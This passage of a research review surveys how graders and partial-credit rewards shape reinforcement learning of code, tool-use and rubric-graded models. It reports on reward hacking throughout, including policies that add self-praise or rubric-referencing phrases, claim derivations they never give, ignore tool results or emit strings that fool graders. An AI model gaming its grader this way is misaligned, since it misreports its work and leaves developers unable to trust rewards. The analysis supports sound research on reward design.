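In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight language models judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, most of them written by the same models, and compared the verdicts with test results. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, which is now several generations old, accepted 72% of the Java methods that passed their tests and 50% of those that failed. In Python it accepted 46% of the passing functions and 35% of the failing ones, so its approval was only weak evidence that a function worked.

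The researchers then read 15 false positives and 15 false negatives from each judge. In 37% of the false positives, the judge overlooked a bug, such as a missing check for empty values that the task explicitly required. In 32%, it lacked information about other parts of the project that a working solution needed. Another 27% involved an ambiguous task description, which was arguably the source of the error rather than the judge. In 33% of the false negatives, the judge criticised statements that were not in the code or reported existing features as missing. In another 19%, it misinterpreted what a statement did.

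Newer judges seem to reject correct code more often than they accept buggy code, at least on short functions. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired correct and buggy solutions to more than 700 benchmark tasks and asked five models whether each solution met the task description. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, accepted 2.4% to 6.6% of the buggy programs and rejected 26% to 59% of the correct ones, depending on the benchmark. When the models rejected correct code, they most often gave a vague claim of faulty logic as the reason, and in 14% of these rejections they cited a requirement that the task did not contain.

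Stricter questioning often led graders to accept less buggy code but reject more correct code. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o to explain its verdicts, it stopped accepting buggy programs on two of the three benchmarks, but the share of correct programs it rejected rose from 26% to 59% on one and from 36% to 74% on the other.

These findings count against the idea that judges are generally lenient, but they may understate false positives in training. Most of Jin and Chen's buggy programs contain a deliberately inserted fault, whereas a policy in training produces its own mistakes, which tend to look plausible. Crupi and colleagues also found inserted faults easier to detect. GPT-4-turbo, which had accepted half of the failing Java methods, spotted at least 88% of the bugs they inserted into code it had correctly approved. It may have done so partly because it rejects code readily, since it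 also rejected 21% of the Java methods and 36% of the Python functions after rewrites that preserved their behavior.

Judges may also be worse at ranking wrong programs against each other than at picking out a correct one. *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar et al., 2025) tested reward models, networks that read an answer and return a score, on sets of five solutions per problem. On one benchmark, the four reward models put the best solution first in 70% to 75% of cases but the worst one last in only 39% to 46%. Running tests written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B identified the best solution in 69% of cases and the worst in 74%. These reward models are not rubric graders, and they too date from 2025 or earlier. The result matters most when every attempt in a group fails.

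### Is 90% accuracy good enough?

One could argue that the best graders are already about as accurate as people, and that training can tolerate some noise. Whether that is right depends first on how often the policy succeeds. Let π be the share of programs that really meet a criterion, s the share of those that the grader recognises, and f the false-positive rate, the share of the remaining programs that it wrongly credits. Then

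share of credited programs that deserve it = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose the criterion is that the program returns the correct result, and the grader credits 90% of correct programs. The table shows what share of the grader's credit goes to correct programs.

| Correct programs | f = 2% | f = 10% | f = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 50% | 98% | 90% | 69% |
| 10% | 83% | 50% | 20% |
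| 1% | 31% | 8% | 2% |

The lowest rate is close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's best result on inserted bugs, and the highest is between GPT-4-turbo's results for Python and Java. The middle column corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 90%. At that accuracy, 90% of credited programs are correct when the policy solves the task half the time, but only 50% are correct when it solves the task a tenth of the time. RuVerBench is closer to the first case because its agents met 83% of the criteria, but developers often train on tasks that the policy usually fails.

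Balanced accuracy also does not determine f, which RuVerBench does not report separately. A grader that recognises 98% of met criteria and wrongly credits 18% of unmet ones has a balanced accuracy of 90, and so does a grader that recognises 82% and wrongly credits 2%. If a tenth of the programs are correct, 38% of the first grader's credit goes to correct programs, compared with 82% of the second's. For hard tasks, where few programs are correct, the second grader is clearly preferable, even though it misses more of the correct ones.

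False positives have the greatest effect when no attempt succeeds. If a test suite fails all 16 programs in a group, the group contributes nothing to a GRPO update. If a grader instead has a false-positive rate of 10% and its errors are independent, the chance that it credits at least one of 16 wrong programs is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. At a rate of 2%, the chance is still 28%. When the grader credits exactly one and correctness is the only criterion, that program gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a single correct program would get in a group of 16.

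### Random and systematic errors

The effect of these false positives on the policy depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose the grader errs at random, giving each correct program a 90% chance of credit and each wrong one a 10% chance. The average reward is then 0.9 for a correct program and 0.1 for a wrong one. This difference is smaller than with perfect grading, but it still favors correct programs. The wrong programs that receive credit have nothing in common, so their effects on the policy tend to cancel out over many updates. Random error mainly makes training slower and less stable.

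Now suppose that a tenth of the wrong programs reverse the filter on a status column, like Program A in the earlier example, and that the grader accepts all of these but rejects every other wrong program. Its false-positive rate is still 10%, but a program with the reversed filter always earns 1, while a correct program earns 0.9 on average. The policy would get more reward by learning the mistake, so training can make it more common.

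At least some of the measured errors are systematic in this way. GPT-OSS-120B misjudged the same fifth of criteria in most of its runs, and in Moon and colleagues' experiments, changing variable names shifted verdicts in a predictable direction. The errors of leading graders overlap little, so a second model could catch many of the first one's mistakes, but this doesn't help if a single model grades the whole training run.

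An average error rate can't reveal a pattern like the reversed filter, so developers need to measure errors for each kind of mistake. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how to do this with a simulated customer-support desk, a tool-using task outside coding. Mohammadi inserted known faults into correct runs and compared how often a judge flagged the faulty and original versions. A judge with 14 billion parameters that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on which of four kinds of fault they had. But these faults left the reply unchanged, so the judge flagged the correct originals just as often and detected none of the faults. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

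## Rewards for naming and calling the right tools

Some developers have a program compare each tool call with a reference call. This avoids a grading model's misreadings, but it rewards the call's form, and a call with nearly the right form can still fetch the wrong record. Developers disagree over how much credit such calls should earn.

### ToolRL's credit for each part of a call

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained small models on 4,000 tool-use examples with reference calls. Their reward compares the text of the policy's calls with the reference and ignores what the tools return. It adds up three scores:

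- **Tool names:** the number of names that appear in both the policy's calls and the reference, divided by the number that appear in either (at most 1 point).
- **Parameter names:** the same ratio, worked out for each reference call (at most 1 point per call).
- **Parameter values:** 1 point for every value that exactly equals the one in the reference.

The program pairs the policy's calls with the reference calls in whatever way gives the highest total, then converts the total to a scale from −3 to 3:

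correctness reward = 6 × (points earned / points available) − 3

Output in the required format earns one more point, so the maximum is 4.

Suppose the reference call passes the name "Ruiz" to find_customer, a tool with one parameter. Three points are available. A policy that calls the same tool with "Reis" looks up the wrong person, but it earns one point for the tool and one for the parameter, so its reward is 6 × 2/3 − 3, or +1. A call with five parameters and one wrong value earns six of seven points, for a reward of +2.14. A single mistake therefore lowers the reward less when the call has more parameters, as it does in a longer rubric.

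Qian and colleagues sample four responses per task. Suppose the first response is correct (+3), two search for the wrong customer because they pass the wrong value (+1 each), and the last calls an unrelated tool with unrelated parameters (−3). The advantages are +1.15 for the correct call, +0.23 for each call with the wrong value and −1.61 for the last, so training slightly reinforces searching for the wrong customer. With an all-or-nothing reward, the advantages would be −0.58 for each of those searches and +1.73 for the correct call.

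### The case for graded credit

Qian and colleagues argue that a single pass/fail verdict on a tool call gives the policy little to learn from, because a call has too many parts. They compared their reward with three stricter versions. The table gives the resulting accuracy, in percent, on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL), a tool-calling benchmark.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
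|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, as above | 46.2 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| Tool names and parameter names must match exactly, values still earn separate credit | 40.7 | 52.1 | 39.8 |
| All arguments of a call must match | 37.7 | 51.4 | 38.6 |
| Everything must match | 36.7 | 51.4 | 36.0 |

The graded reward did best on all three models, though on Qwen2.5-3B it beat the strictest version by only 1.6 points. The gains came from different abilities in different models. The graded reward made the smallest Qwen model much better at recognising requests that none of its tools could serve (56%, against 12% with the strictest reward), but hardly changed its accuracy on one set of ordinary calls. Llama showed the opposite pattern. Every model scored below 6% on multi-turn tasks under every reward, so the ablation provides little evidence about long tasks.

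Training on the form of calls also improved final answers. On Bamboogle, where the models answered questions using web search, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 44.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 52.0% to 60.0% for the 3-billion one. Qian and colleagues do not report Bamboogle results for the stricter rewards.

Their other experiments show that credit for form can also reduce accuracy. When they made the format point worth as much as the maximum for correctness, accuracy fell by 6.7 points for the smallest model and by one to two points for the others. A bonus for longer reasoning made the Qwen models reason at greater length, but the smallest model's accuracy dropped from 46.2% to 33.2%. A high training reward also did not guarantee good results. Models that had first learned from demonstrations earned more reward during training, but at 3 billion parameters they scored 46.4%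 on BFCL, compared with 53.0% for the model trained without demonstrations.

### Right arguments on the wrong tool

Because ToolRL adds its scores, a policy can earn credit for its arguments even when it calls the wrong tool. If the policy calls delete_customer with the name "Ruiz", it gets both points for the arguments and none for the tool. Its reward is +1, the same as for looking up the wrong customer with the right tool.

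In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) call this a leak and prevent it with a gated reward. The reward gives 0.4 for the right tool name, another 0.3 if all the parameter names match, and a final 0.3 if all the values match. A call that fails at one level earns nothing from later levels. The table compares the rewards for single-parameter calls, excluding credit for format.

| Call | ToolRL (−3 to 3) | MATCH (0 to 1) | All-or-nothing |
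|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | +3 | 1 | Full credit |
| Right tool and parameter, wrong value | +1 | 0.7 | None |
| Right tool, wrong parameter name | −1 | 0.4 | None |
| Wrong tool, right parameter and value | +1 | 0 | None |
| Everything wrong | −3 | 0 | None |

The gate removes all credit for calling the wrong tool, but a call to the right tool with a wrong value still earns 70% of the maximum. This is slightly more than under ToolRL, where such a call reaches two-thirds of the scale. MATCH is stricter about calls with many parameters, because one wrong value loses the whole final 0.3.

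Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ToolRL's 4,000 examples and changed only the reward between runs. They compared the rewards twice, once with all the examples and once with a curriculum that selects examples of suitable difficulty. Besides BFCL, they tested the models on API-Bank, which measures how well a model calls 73 tools in conversations. The scores are percentages.

| Reward | API-Bank, all examples | API-Bank, curriculum | BFCL, all examples | BFCL, curriculum |
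|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 60.5 | 64.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| ToolRL | 64.3 | 65.3 | 57.7 | 60.1 |
| MATCH | 66.7 | 72.2 | 59.6 | 62.9 |

Graded credit beat all-or-nothing credit in every column, which supports Qian and colleagues, and the gated reward did better still. The runs on all examples give a cleaner comparison because the curriculum uses the reward to estimate difficulty, so changing the reward also changes which examples the policy trains on. In those runs, the gated reward scored 2.4 points higher than ToolRL's on API-Bank and 1.9 points higher on BFCL. Stricter argument matching may explain some of that lead. The advantage also varies by model. With the curriculum included, MATCH scored only about one point above ToolRL's published API-Bank results for the two smaller Qwen models, but 6.5 points above them for Llama-3.2-3B.

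Liu and colleagues also trained a policy on the name credit alone, which resembles a rubric criterion such as "uses the customer search tool". The policy scored 64.2% on API-Bank, barely above the untrained model's 62.5%, and on the hardest level it scored 37.4%, below the untrained model's 44.3%. Adding credit for parameter names raised the hardest-level score to 45.8%, and adding credit for values raised it to 62.6%. The exact weights mattered less. Seven different weightings of all three kinds of credit gave overall scores between 69.3% and 72.5%.

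### Calling a search tool without using the results

A well-formed tool call is useless if the agent ignores the result. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang et al., 2025) studies this problem in research agents that answer questions with search tools. The usual reward covers the format of the agent's output, including its tool calls, and the correctness of its final answer. The paper defines "tool-call hacking" as earning a high reward this way with reasoning that does not depend on what the tools return.

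They left out coding and mathematical tools because failures there usually show up as errors or wrong values. That is true of a crash, but a program like the one with the reversed filter in the slope example runs without an error, so its failure isn't visible in the same way.

Ma and colleagues looked for the problem in two ways. They retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools and counted its calls in 1,000 runs from each test set. Web searches made up 94.6% of the calls, and the browser, which the agent needs to read the pages it finds, only 3.2%. They also tracked how evenly the agent spread its calls during training, using normalised entropy:

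H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K

where pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i and K is the number of tools. Equal use of every tool gives 1, and using only one gives 0. The retrained agent's entropy fell as training went on. This is suggestive at most, since an agent may rely on one tool because it works best.

In the other, more direct check, Ma and colleagues replaced the text inside a tool's response with the single word "content" and left the structure intact. DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and went on to its next step. Ma and colleagues print one example and describe the pattern as consistent, but they don't report how often it occurred.

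Their remedy makes the agent state after every tool response whether it helped and, if so, cite the passages it used. A program checks that the cited passages exist, but an agent could pass this check by citing arbitrary passages. The training therefore also tests whether the agent's judgment depends on the passages it cites. It replaces them with unrelated text and rewards the agent if it becomes less confident that the response helped. When the agent has called a response unhelpful, the training inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in that confidence. A final component at first rewards answers that the cited evidence supports, then increasingly rewards correct ones.

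On seven question-answering test sets, the new agent scored 0.6 to 7.6 points higher than the retrained DeepResearcher on F1, which measures overlap with the reference answers. The gain was 4.2 to 10.6 points when a language model judged the answers, but that figure deserves more caution because a judge's approval was also part of the training reward. The new agent was first trained on demonstrations from GPT-5, but these can't explain the gain by themselves, since a version with only that first stage did worse than DeepResearcher on every set.

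Adding an irrelevant tool also hurt the new agent's performance less. When Ma and colleagues did this, the original DeepResearcher's score on a set of biomedical questions fell from 38.9 to 31.8, while the new agent's fell from 45.6 to 43.9. They give no rate for blanked responses here either, so we don't know how much less often the new agent ignores its evidence.

### Too few calls and too many

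Rewards can also distort how often a policy calls tools. ScienceOne AI (2026), in *S1-VL*, describes a model that answers scientific questions about images and can write Python code to crop or enlarge them. The first version of its reward was

R = 0.5 × correct answer + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × tool efficiency

To discourage needless calls, the efficiency score gave full marks for zero or one call and less for each further one. A judge model gave the consistency score by checking whether the reasoning supported the answer and, if the policy had cropped the image, whether the crop showed what was needed.

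A correct, well-reasoned answer without a tool call therefore earned the maximum of 1.0. The same answer with a useless crop lost half its consistency score and earned 0.85. Calling the tool could only lower the reward unless it made the answer more accurate. Early in training, answers without tools were also more reliable, so the policy stopped calling the tool altogether.

ScienceOne AI changed the efficiency score for zero calls to 0 and moved half of the 0.2 weight on efficiency to a bonus for making at least one call. A correct, well-reasoned answer then earns 0.8 without a call, 0.85 with one useless crop and 1.0 with one useful crop. The revised reward brings the tool back into use, but it also gives slightly more reward for a useless crop than for none. According to the accompanying description, a wrong answer earns zero even with a crop, although the printed formula omits this rule.

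*S1-VL* reports that the revision stopped the collapse, but gives no figures for how often the policy called the tool before or after the change. Training with the new reward was useful, since accuracy on one test of high-resolution images was 91.4% with this stage of training and 86.4% without it. But the paper doesn't give accuracy under the old reward.

*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports both too little and too much tool use in one system. The policy is a judge of long answers to factual questions, not a coding model. It receives two answers, searches reference sources for evidence and picks the better answer. It earns 1 point for a correct verdict and, only when the verdict is correct, another 0.5 for choosing the right search tool.

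When Hu and colleagues removed the tool credit, the policy searched less, wrote shorter responses and became less accurate. They call this "lazy searching". When they kept the credit but gave it regardless of the verdict, the policy searched excessively, both in training and in later tests. They think this happened because a suitable search earned a sizeable reward even when the verdict was wrong. The explanation is plausible, but they do not report how many searches the policy made or how much accuracy it lost.

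Doubling the tool credit while keeping the gate made no significant difference to average accuracy, which was 86.9% with one weight and 89.6% with the other. In this system, at least, whether tool credit depended on a correct verdict mattered more than the size of the credit.

### Partial credit for database queries

In text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query in SQL, a verifier can run the policy's query and a reference query and check whether they return the same result. *Progress-SQL* (2026) describes this reward as highly sparse, like other pass/fail rewards.

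Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025) therefore added partial credit in *Reasoning-SQL*. *Reward Blindness* (2026) describes their reward as a weighted sum of five parts: the execution result, the choice of tables and columns, the overlap of short word sequences with the reference query, valid syntax, and a language model judge's verdict.

Credit for tables and columns works much like ToolRL's credit for tool names. *ReEx-SQL* (2025) gives the formula for one such reward:

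entity reward = tables and columns named in both queries / tables and columns named in the reference

If a question asks for orders above $100 and the policy's query returns those below $100, the query still gets full marks on this part because it names the same tables and columns as the reference. Naming extra tables doesn't lower the score either, since the formula divides only by what the reference contains. ToolRL's ratio, by contrast, falls when a policy calls extra tools.

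*Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. Its reward is 1 if the query returns the right result, 0.1 if it merely runs, and 0 otherwise. GRPO can magnify even this small partial credit. The paper samples 16 queries per question. If none is correct but eight run, those eight get an advantage of +1 and the other eight get −1, which teaches the policy to write valid SQL when it can't yet answer the question. If one query is correct and the other 15 only run, each of the 15 gets −0.26, so training discourages the wrong queries even though they run.

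Yao and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder with their reward on one benchmark's training data and compared the results with Reasoning-SQL's published scores for the same base model. The table shows the percentage of queries that returned the right result on three benchmarks.

| Model | BIRD | Spider | Spider-DK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 61.5 | 86.6 | 73.6 |
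| Reasoning-SQL, partial credit | 64.2 | 81.4 | 73.0 |
| Arctic, almost only execution | 66.5 | 87.2 | 75.1 |

The execution reward led to higher scores on all three, but the two teams also filtered their training data differently, and Yao and colleagues were unsure whether Reasoning-SQL's scores used an extra step to select tables and columns. The large gap on Spider is especially weak evidence about rewards, because Reasoning-SQL scored five points below the untrained model there, so differences in prompts or testing may explain much of the gap. On BIRD, where the gap is 2.3 points, the model trained with partial credit still improved on its starting point.

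Yao and colleagues also tried more detailed rewards in their own system. None produced a significant improvement, and the policies became "lazy", earning easy partial credit instead of producing correct results. This supports the case against such rewards, but Yao and colleagues give no numbers.

Checking queries by executing them also produces false positives. Many reference queries in the training data returned an empty result, which a wrong query can easily match. Before training, Yao and colleagues removed about 3,100 examples whose reference queries returned empty results or ran slowly.

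Partial credit can also come from executing the query. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes how Think2SQL, another training method, gives near-correct queries credit for precision, recall and cardinality (roughly, whether the result contains wrong data, misses right data or has the wrong number of rows). In Yao and colleagues' comparison of 7-billion-parameter models, the model trained with their simpler reward scored 63.9% on BIRD, and the Think2SQL model scored 56.1%. However, they again took the other method's score from its own paper, and the training differed in other ways.

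The later journal version of *Think2SQL* reports the opposite result. In its systematic study of Qwen3 models, a detailed reward guided by execution significantly outperformed both a pass/fail reward and earlier designs. The disagreement is therefore partly about what earns credit. The verifier must run the query to give credit for a partly correct result, just as it must run code to reward the share of tests passed, but a query can earn full marks for its tables and columns without running.

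## Why training finds the cheaper route to credit

A reward that gives credit to wrong code doesn't always teach a policy to write more of it. In the tool-calling experiments, policies trained with partial credit often ended up more accurate than those trained without it. The argument that rubric rewards favor superficial compliance depends on four premises:

1. Some outputs earn credit without achieving the result.
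2. These outputs are easier to produce than correct ones.
3. The policy produces them often enough during training for the reward to reinforce them.
4. Nothing else in the reward cancels what they gain.

If all four premises hold, training should make superficial compliance more common. Grader errors and partial credit support the first premise for code. Most of the training experiments that test the whole argument come from medicine, science and mathematics, so they apply to code only by analogy.

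### Why bias accumulates and noise does not

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a grader's score as

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is systematic error, here consistently higher scores for some feature that doesn't improve the output, such as a particular phrase. Noise is random error, which tends to cancel out over many updates. In this model, reward hacking means the average bias term rises during training while average true quality stays flat or falls.

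Suppose half of the outputs contain such a phrase, and the grader adds 0.1 to their scores. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.3, and true quality is the same with and without the phrase. In one group of eight outputs, noise typically separates the average scores of the two halves by about 0.21 (0.3 × √(1/4 + 1/4)), which hides the bonus. Averaged over 100 such groups, the difference due to noise shrinks to about 0.02, but the bonus is still 0.1. Training therefore makes the phrase more common. It would do so even if the phrase made outputs worse, as long as the loss in quality lowered their scores by less than 0.1.

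With a real grader, nobody can observe the three terms separately. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training environment with a known bias. One grader scores each output against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 if it detects a chosen feature. They tested four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific output format. For each, they trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and, separately, on health questions.

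Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, where the total reward kept rising while the rubric score without the bonus levelled off or fell. In the other two (blessings in instruction following and the format in health answers), the policy didn't exploit the bias before training ended, perhaps because such outputs are rare in those tasks.

The bonus for self-praise did the most damage, lowering the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas training without a bias raised it to 47.4. The bonuses for words and blessings did less harm, with final scores of 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the untrained model's. Because the bonuses are artificial, these results show how a policy responds to a bias, but not how strong the biases of ordinary graders are.

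### Credit for missing content

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the credit gained in training with ordinary graders was undeserved. Their tasks were medical and scientific questions, not code. In each domain, they trained Qwen2.5-7B once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

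Their main measure looks only at newly credited criteria, which the training grader marks as met at one checkpoint but didn't at the previous one, 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 200 and the whole panel rejects criteria weighing 78, the rate is 39%. The measure probably understates the undeserved credit, because a criterion doesn't count as undeserved if even one panel member accepts it.

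| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The panel judged that, by the end of training with the weak grader, most of the new credit was for criteria the answers did not meet. Before training, the same grader had wrongly credited only 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria. Those rates are shares of all criteria, not of new credit, but it would have been hard to predict from them how much undeserved credit the policy would learn to earn.

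The exploitation rate can rise partly because genuine improvements run out, so errors make up a larger share of new credit. But an outside test suggests that the medical answers also got worse. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader improved until the end. Larger policies didn't help. With 14 or 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

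The weak grader's scores kept rising throughout training, so they could not be used to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal in the policy's probabilities. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

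GPT-5.4 helped sort the 53,447 undeserved credits into three types:

- **Partly met requirements (36.0%):** the criterion asks for several things, and the grader accepts an answer with only some of them.
- **Missing content treated as present (34.6%):** the grader infers a claim or an explanation that the answer never gives.
- **Loose matching (29.4%):** the grader accepts a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

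The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Graders in the RuVerBench study also accepted partly met criteria on coding tasks, so at least that type of error occurs with code.

The panel consists of language models, which may miss the same errors as the training grader. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained with judges that don't reason before scoring soon learned to hack them. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well even with a stronger reference judge, but only by writing adversarial outputs that also deceived the judges used in public benchmarks. Approval from a second model is therefore weaker evidence than a sound test.

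### Easy criteria and hard ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues from medical rubrics that a weighted sum makes easy criteria attractive. If two criteria have the same weight, raising the probability of meeting either one by ten percentage points adds the same amount to the expected reward, even if one is much harder to meet. A rubric may give as much weight to reminding a patient to drink water as to deciding correctly whether the patient needs emergency care. The reminder takes one sentence, while the decision requires clinical reasoning that the policy may not be able to do reliably.

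This describes the behavior that the reward favors, which training does not always produce. The study therefore checked the incentive before any training by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and grading them again.

| Edit to the answer | Average change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
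| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

A paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, so only the first edit had a clear effect. An answer could lose its most important advice and still earn a higher reward by naming one more item.

As the edits suggest, training with this reward raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. The physician-written criteria test whether the answer gets the decision right for the patient. The trained answers were about four times as long and often buried the key advice.

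The size of the problem depends on what the criteria require. Merely naming an item also earned credit in dialogue tasks, but had no detectable benefit in writing or in science, where the criteria required specific derivations. In a comparison of the four domains, the appropriateness of the answers fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Science answers got worse because the rubric still gave credit for correct material that nobody had requested. The writing rubric also rewarded extra material, and the study doesn't explain why writing improved. A code criterion such as "loads the data with pandas" resembles the medical ones because a single line can satisfy it.

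*Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana, 2026) tracked each part of a rubric while training two policies, Molmo 2 and Gemma 4, to answer physics questions about images. The table shows how the average score for each part changed from the first ten training steps to the last ten, and how closely that score correlated with a correct answer within a group. The required format had a further weight of 0.08.

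| Part of the rubric | Weight | Molmo 2 | Gemma 4 | Correlation with correctness (Molmo 2, Gemma 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right principle | 0.15 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.26, 0.42 |
| Right unit | 0.10 | 0.70 to 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.88 | 0.24, 0.35 |
| Valid reasoning | 0.15 | 0.38 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.55 | 0.64, 0.72 |
| Correct answer | 0.50 | About 0.06 throughout | 0.26 to 0.14 | |

The right principle and unit were easy to supply and only weakly related to a correct answer. These criteria still influenced training because correct answers were rare. Under a reward for correctness alone, outputs would have scored differently from each other in 28% of Molmo's groups and 39% of Gemma's, compared with 89% and 95% under the full rubric. In many groups, training therefore reinforced some wrong answers over others based only on the easier criteria.

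These averages cover only outputs in the required format, and training changes which outputs those are, so Gemma's lower figure for correct answers doesn't mean it got worse. Its accuracy on the physics test rose from 4.7% to 17.8% with the rubric, almost as high as the 18.3% it reached with a reward for format and correct answers alone. Molmo's accuracy fell from 5.7% to 4.9% with the rubric, although those results varied widely between runs, and rose to 8.5% with the simpler reward. The extra criteria gave the policies more to learn from, but neither model was more accurate on this test than with the simpler reward.

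How easily a policy can produce a rewarded feature also affects how quickly it exploits the bias after finding it. In five of the six CHERRL runs with reward hacking, use of the rewarded feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the output format, which the untrained model produced only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. A larger bonus didn't speed this up; the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring outputs with each of three bonus sizes.

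### What the policy already produces

Training can only reinforce outputs that the policy actually samples. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this fact to predict reward hacking before training. They studied graders that compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference. Such graders sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. For each of 14 such exploits, they measured its propensity (the share of the policy's outputs that consist of it) and the grader's false-positive rate on it. The expected number of rewarded exploits per training step is then

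exposure = outputs per step × propensity × false-positive rate

With 256 outputs per step, an exploit that appears in 4% of outputs and gets past the grader 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6.1 successful exploits per step. An exploit that appears in only 0.3% of outputs but gets past the grader 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7.

Policies exploited their graders in 12 of the 36 main training runs, which used seven graders. The exploit that took hold first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest propensity in only two. A list of a grader's weaknesses therefore isn't enough to predict which one a policy will exploit first.

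Lyu and colleagues had to put these exploits into the fine-tuning data first. Only 19 of 174,760 outputs from the original policy contained any of them, and control runs without added exploits showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The results therefore also show that a grader's weakness can remain harmless if the policy rarely produces the output that triggers it.

This protection is less likely to apply to superficially compliant code, because an ordinary attempt already involves importing the expected library and calling the expected tool. From the start, a policy is probably much more likely to write code like Program A in the slope example, which calls the right functions on the wrong rows, than to produce a strange string by chance.

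The CHERRL experiments also suggest that policies find a bias sooner when it favors a feature found in successful outputs. Wang, Hao and colleagues calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, dividing the odds that a successful output had the rewarded feature by the odds for an unsuccessful one. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common among successful outputs.

| Rewarded feature | Tasks | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
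|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Output format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

Within each set of tasks, a higher ratio was associated with an earlier start, although six runs are too few to establish a rule. This is probably because reinforcing successful outputs also reinforces the features they contain. Correct programs often call the expected tool, so a policy would probably develop a bias toward that call early in training.

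Exploitation also depends on problem difficulty. All of Lyu and colleagues' cases occurred on hard problems, where the vulnerable graders accepted only about a fifth of outputs early in training. Because acceptance was rare, an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy problems. An exploit gains on average only if the grader accepts it more often than the policy's other outputs. In one run, an exploit with a 30% false-positive rate failed to spread because the grader was already accepting 26% of all outputs. For the same reason, once an exploit fills most of each group, another that the grader accepts even more often can replace it, as happened in several runs.

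Fine-tuning data can introduce exploits by accident. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer science questions. In their baseline, a teacher model saw the rubric and wrote answers intended to maximise the score. The policy first learned to imitate these answers, then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the rubric grader.

After 600 steps, 75.2% of the baseline's answers contained phrases that referred to the rubric or praised the answer's own correctness or completeness. One answer to a physics question included a statement that the full derivation had been given, but no full derivation, and the grader awarded it full marks. A differently trained policy wrote out formulas for the same question and scored 0.648 out of 1. In 41% of the baseline's groups, the grader gave full marks to all eight answers, so the rubric could no longer separate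 good answers from empty ones in those groups.

Wang, Shi and colleagues then regraded the suspicious answers with the same model, instructing it to give no credit for such claims alone. The baseline's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.422, and to 0.404 after a check of the evidence the grader quoted. The grader could therefore reject many of these claims when instructed to, but had not done so during training.

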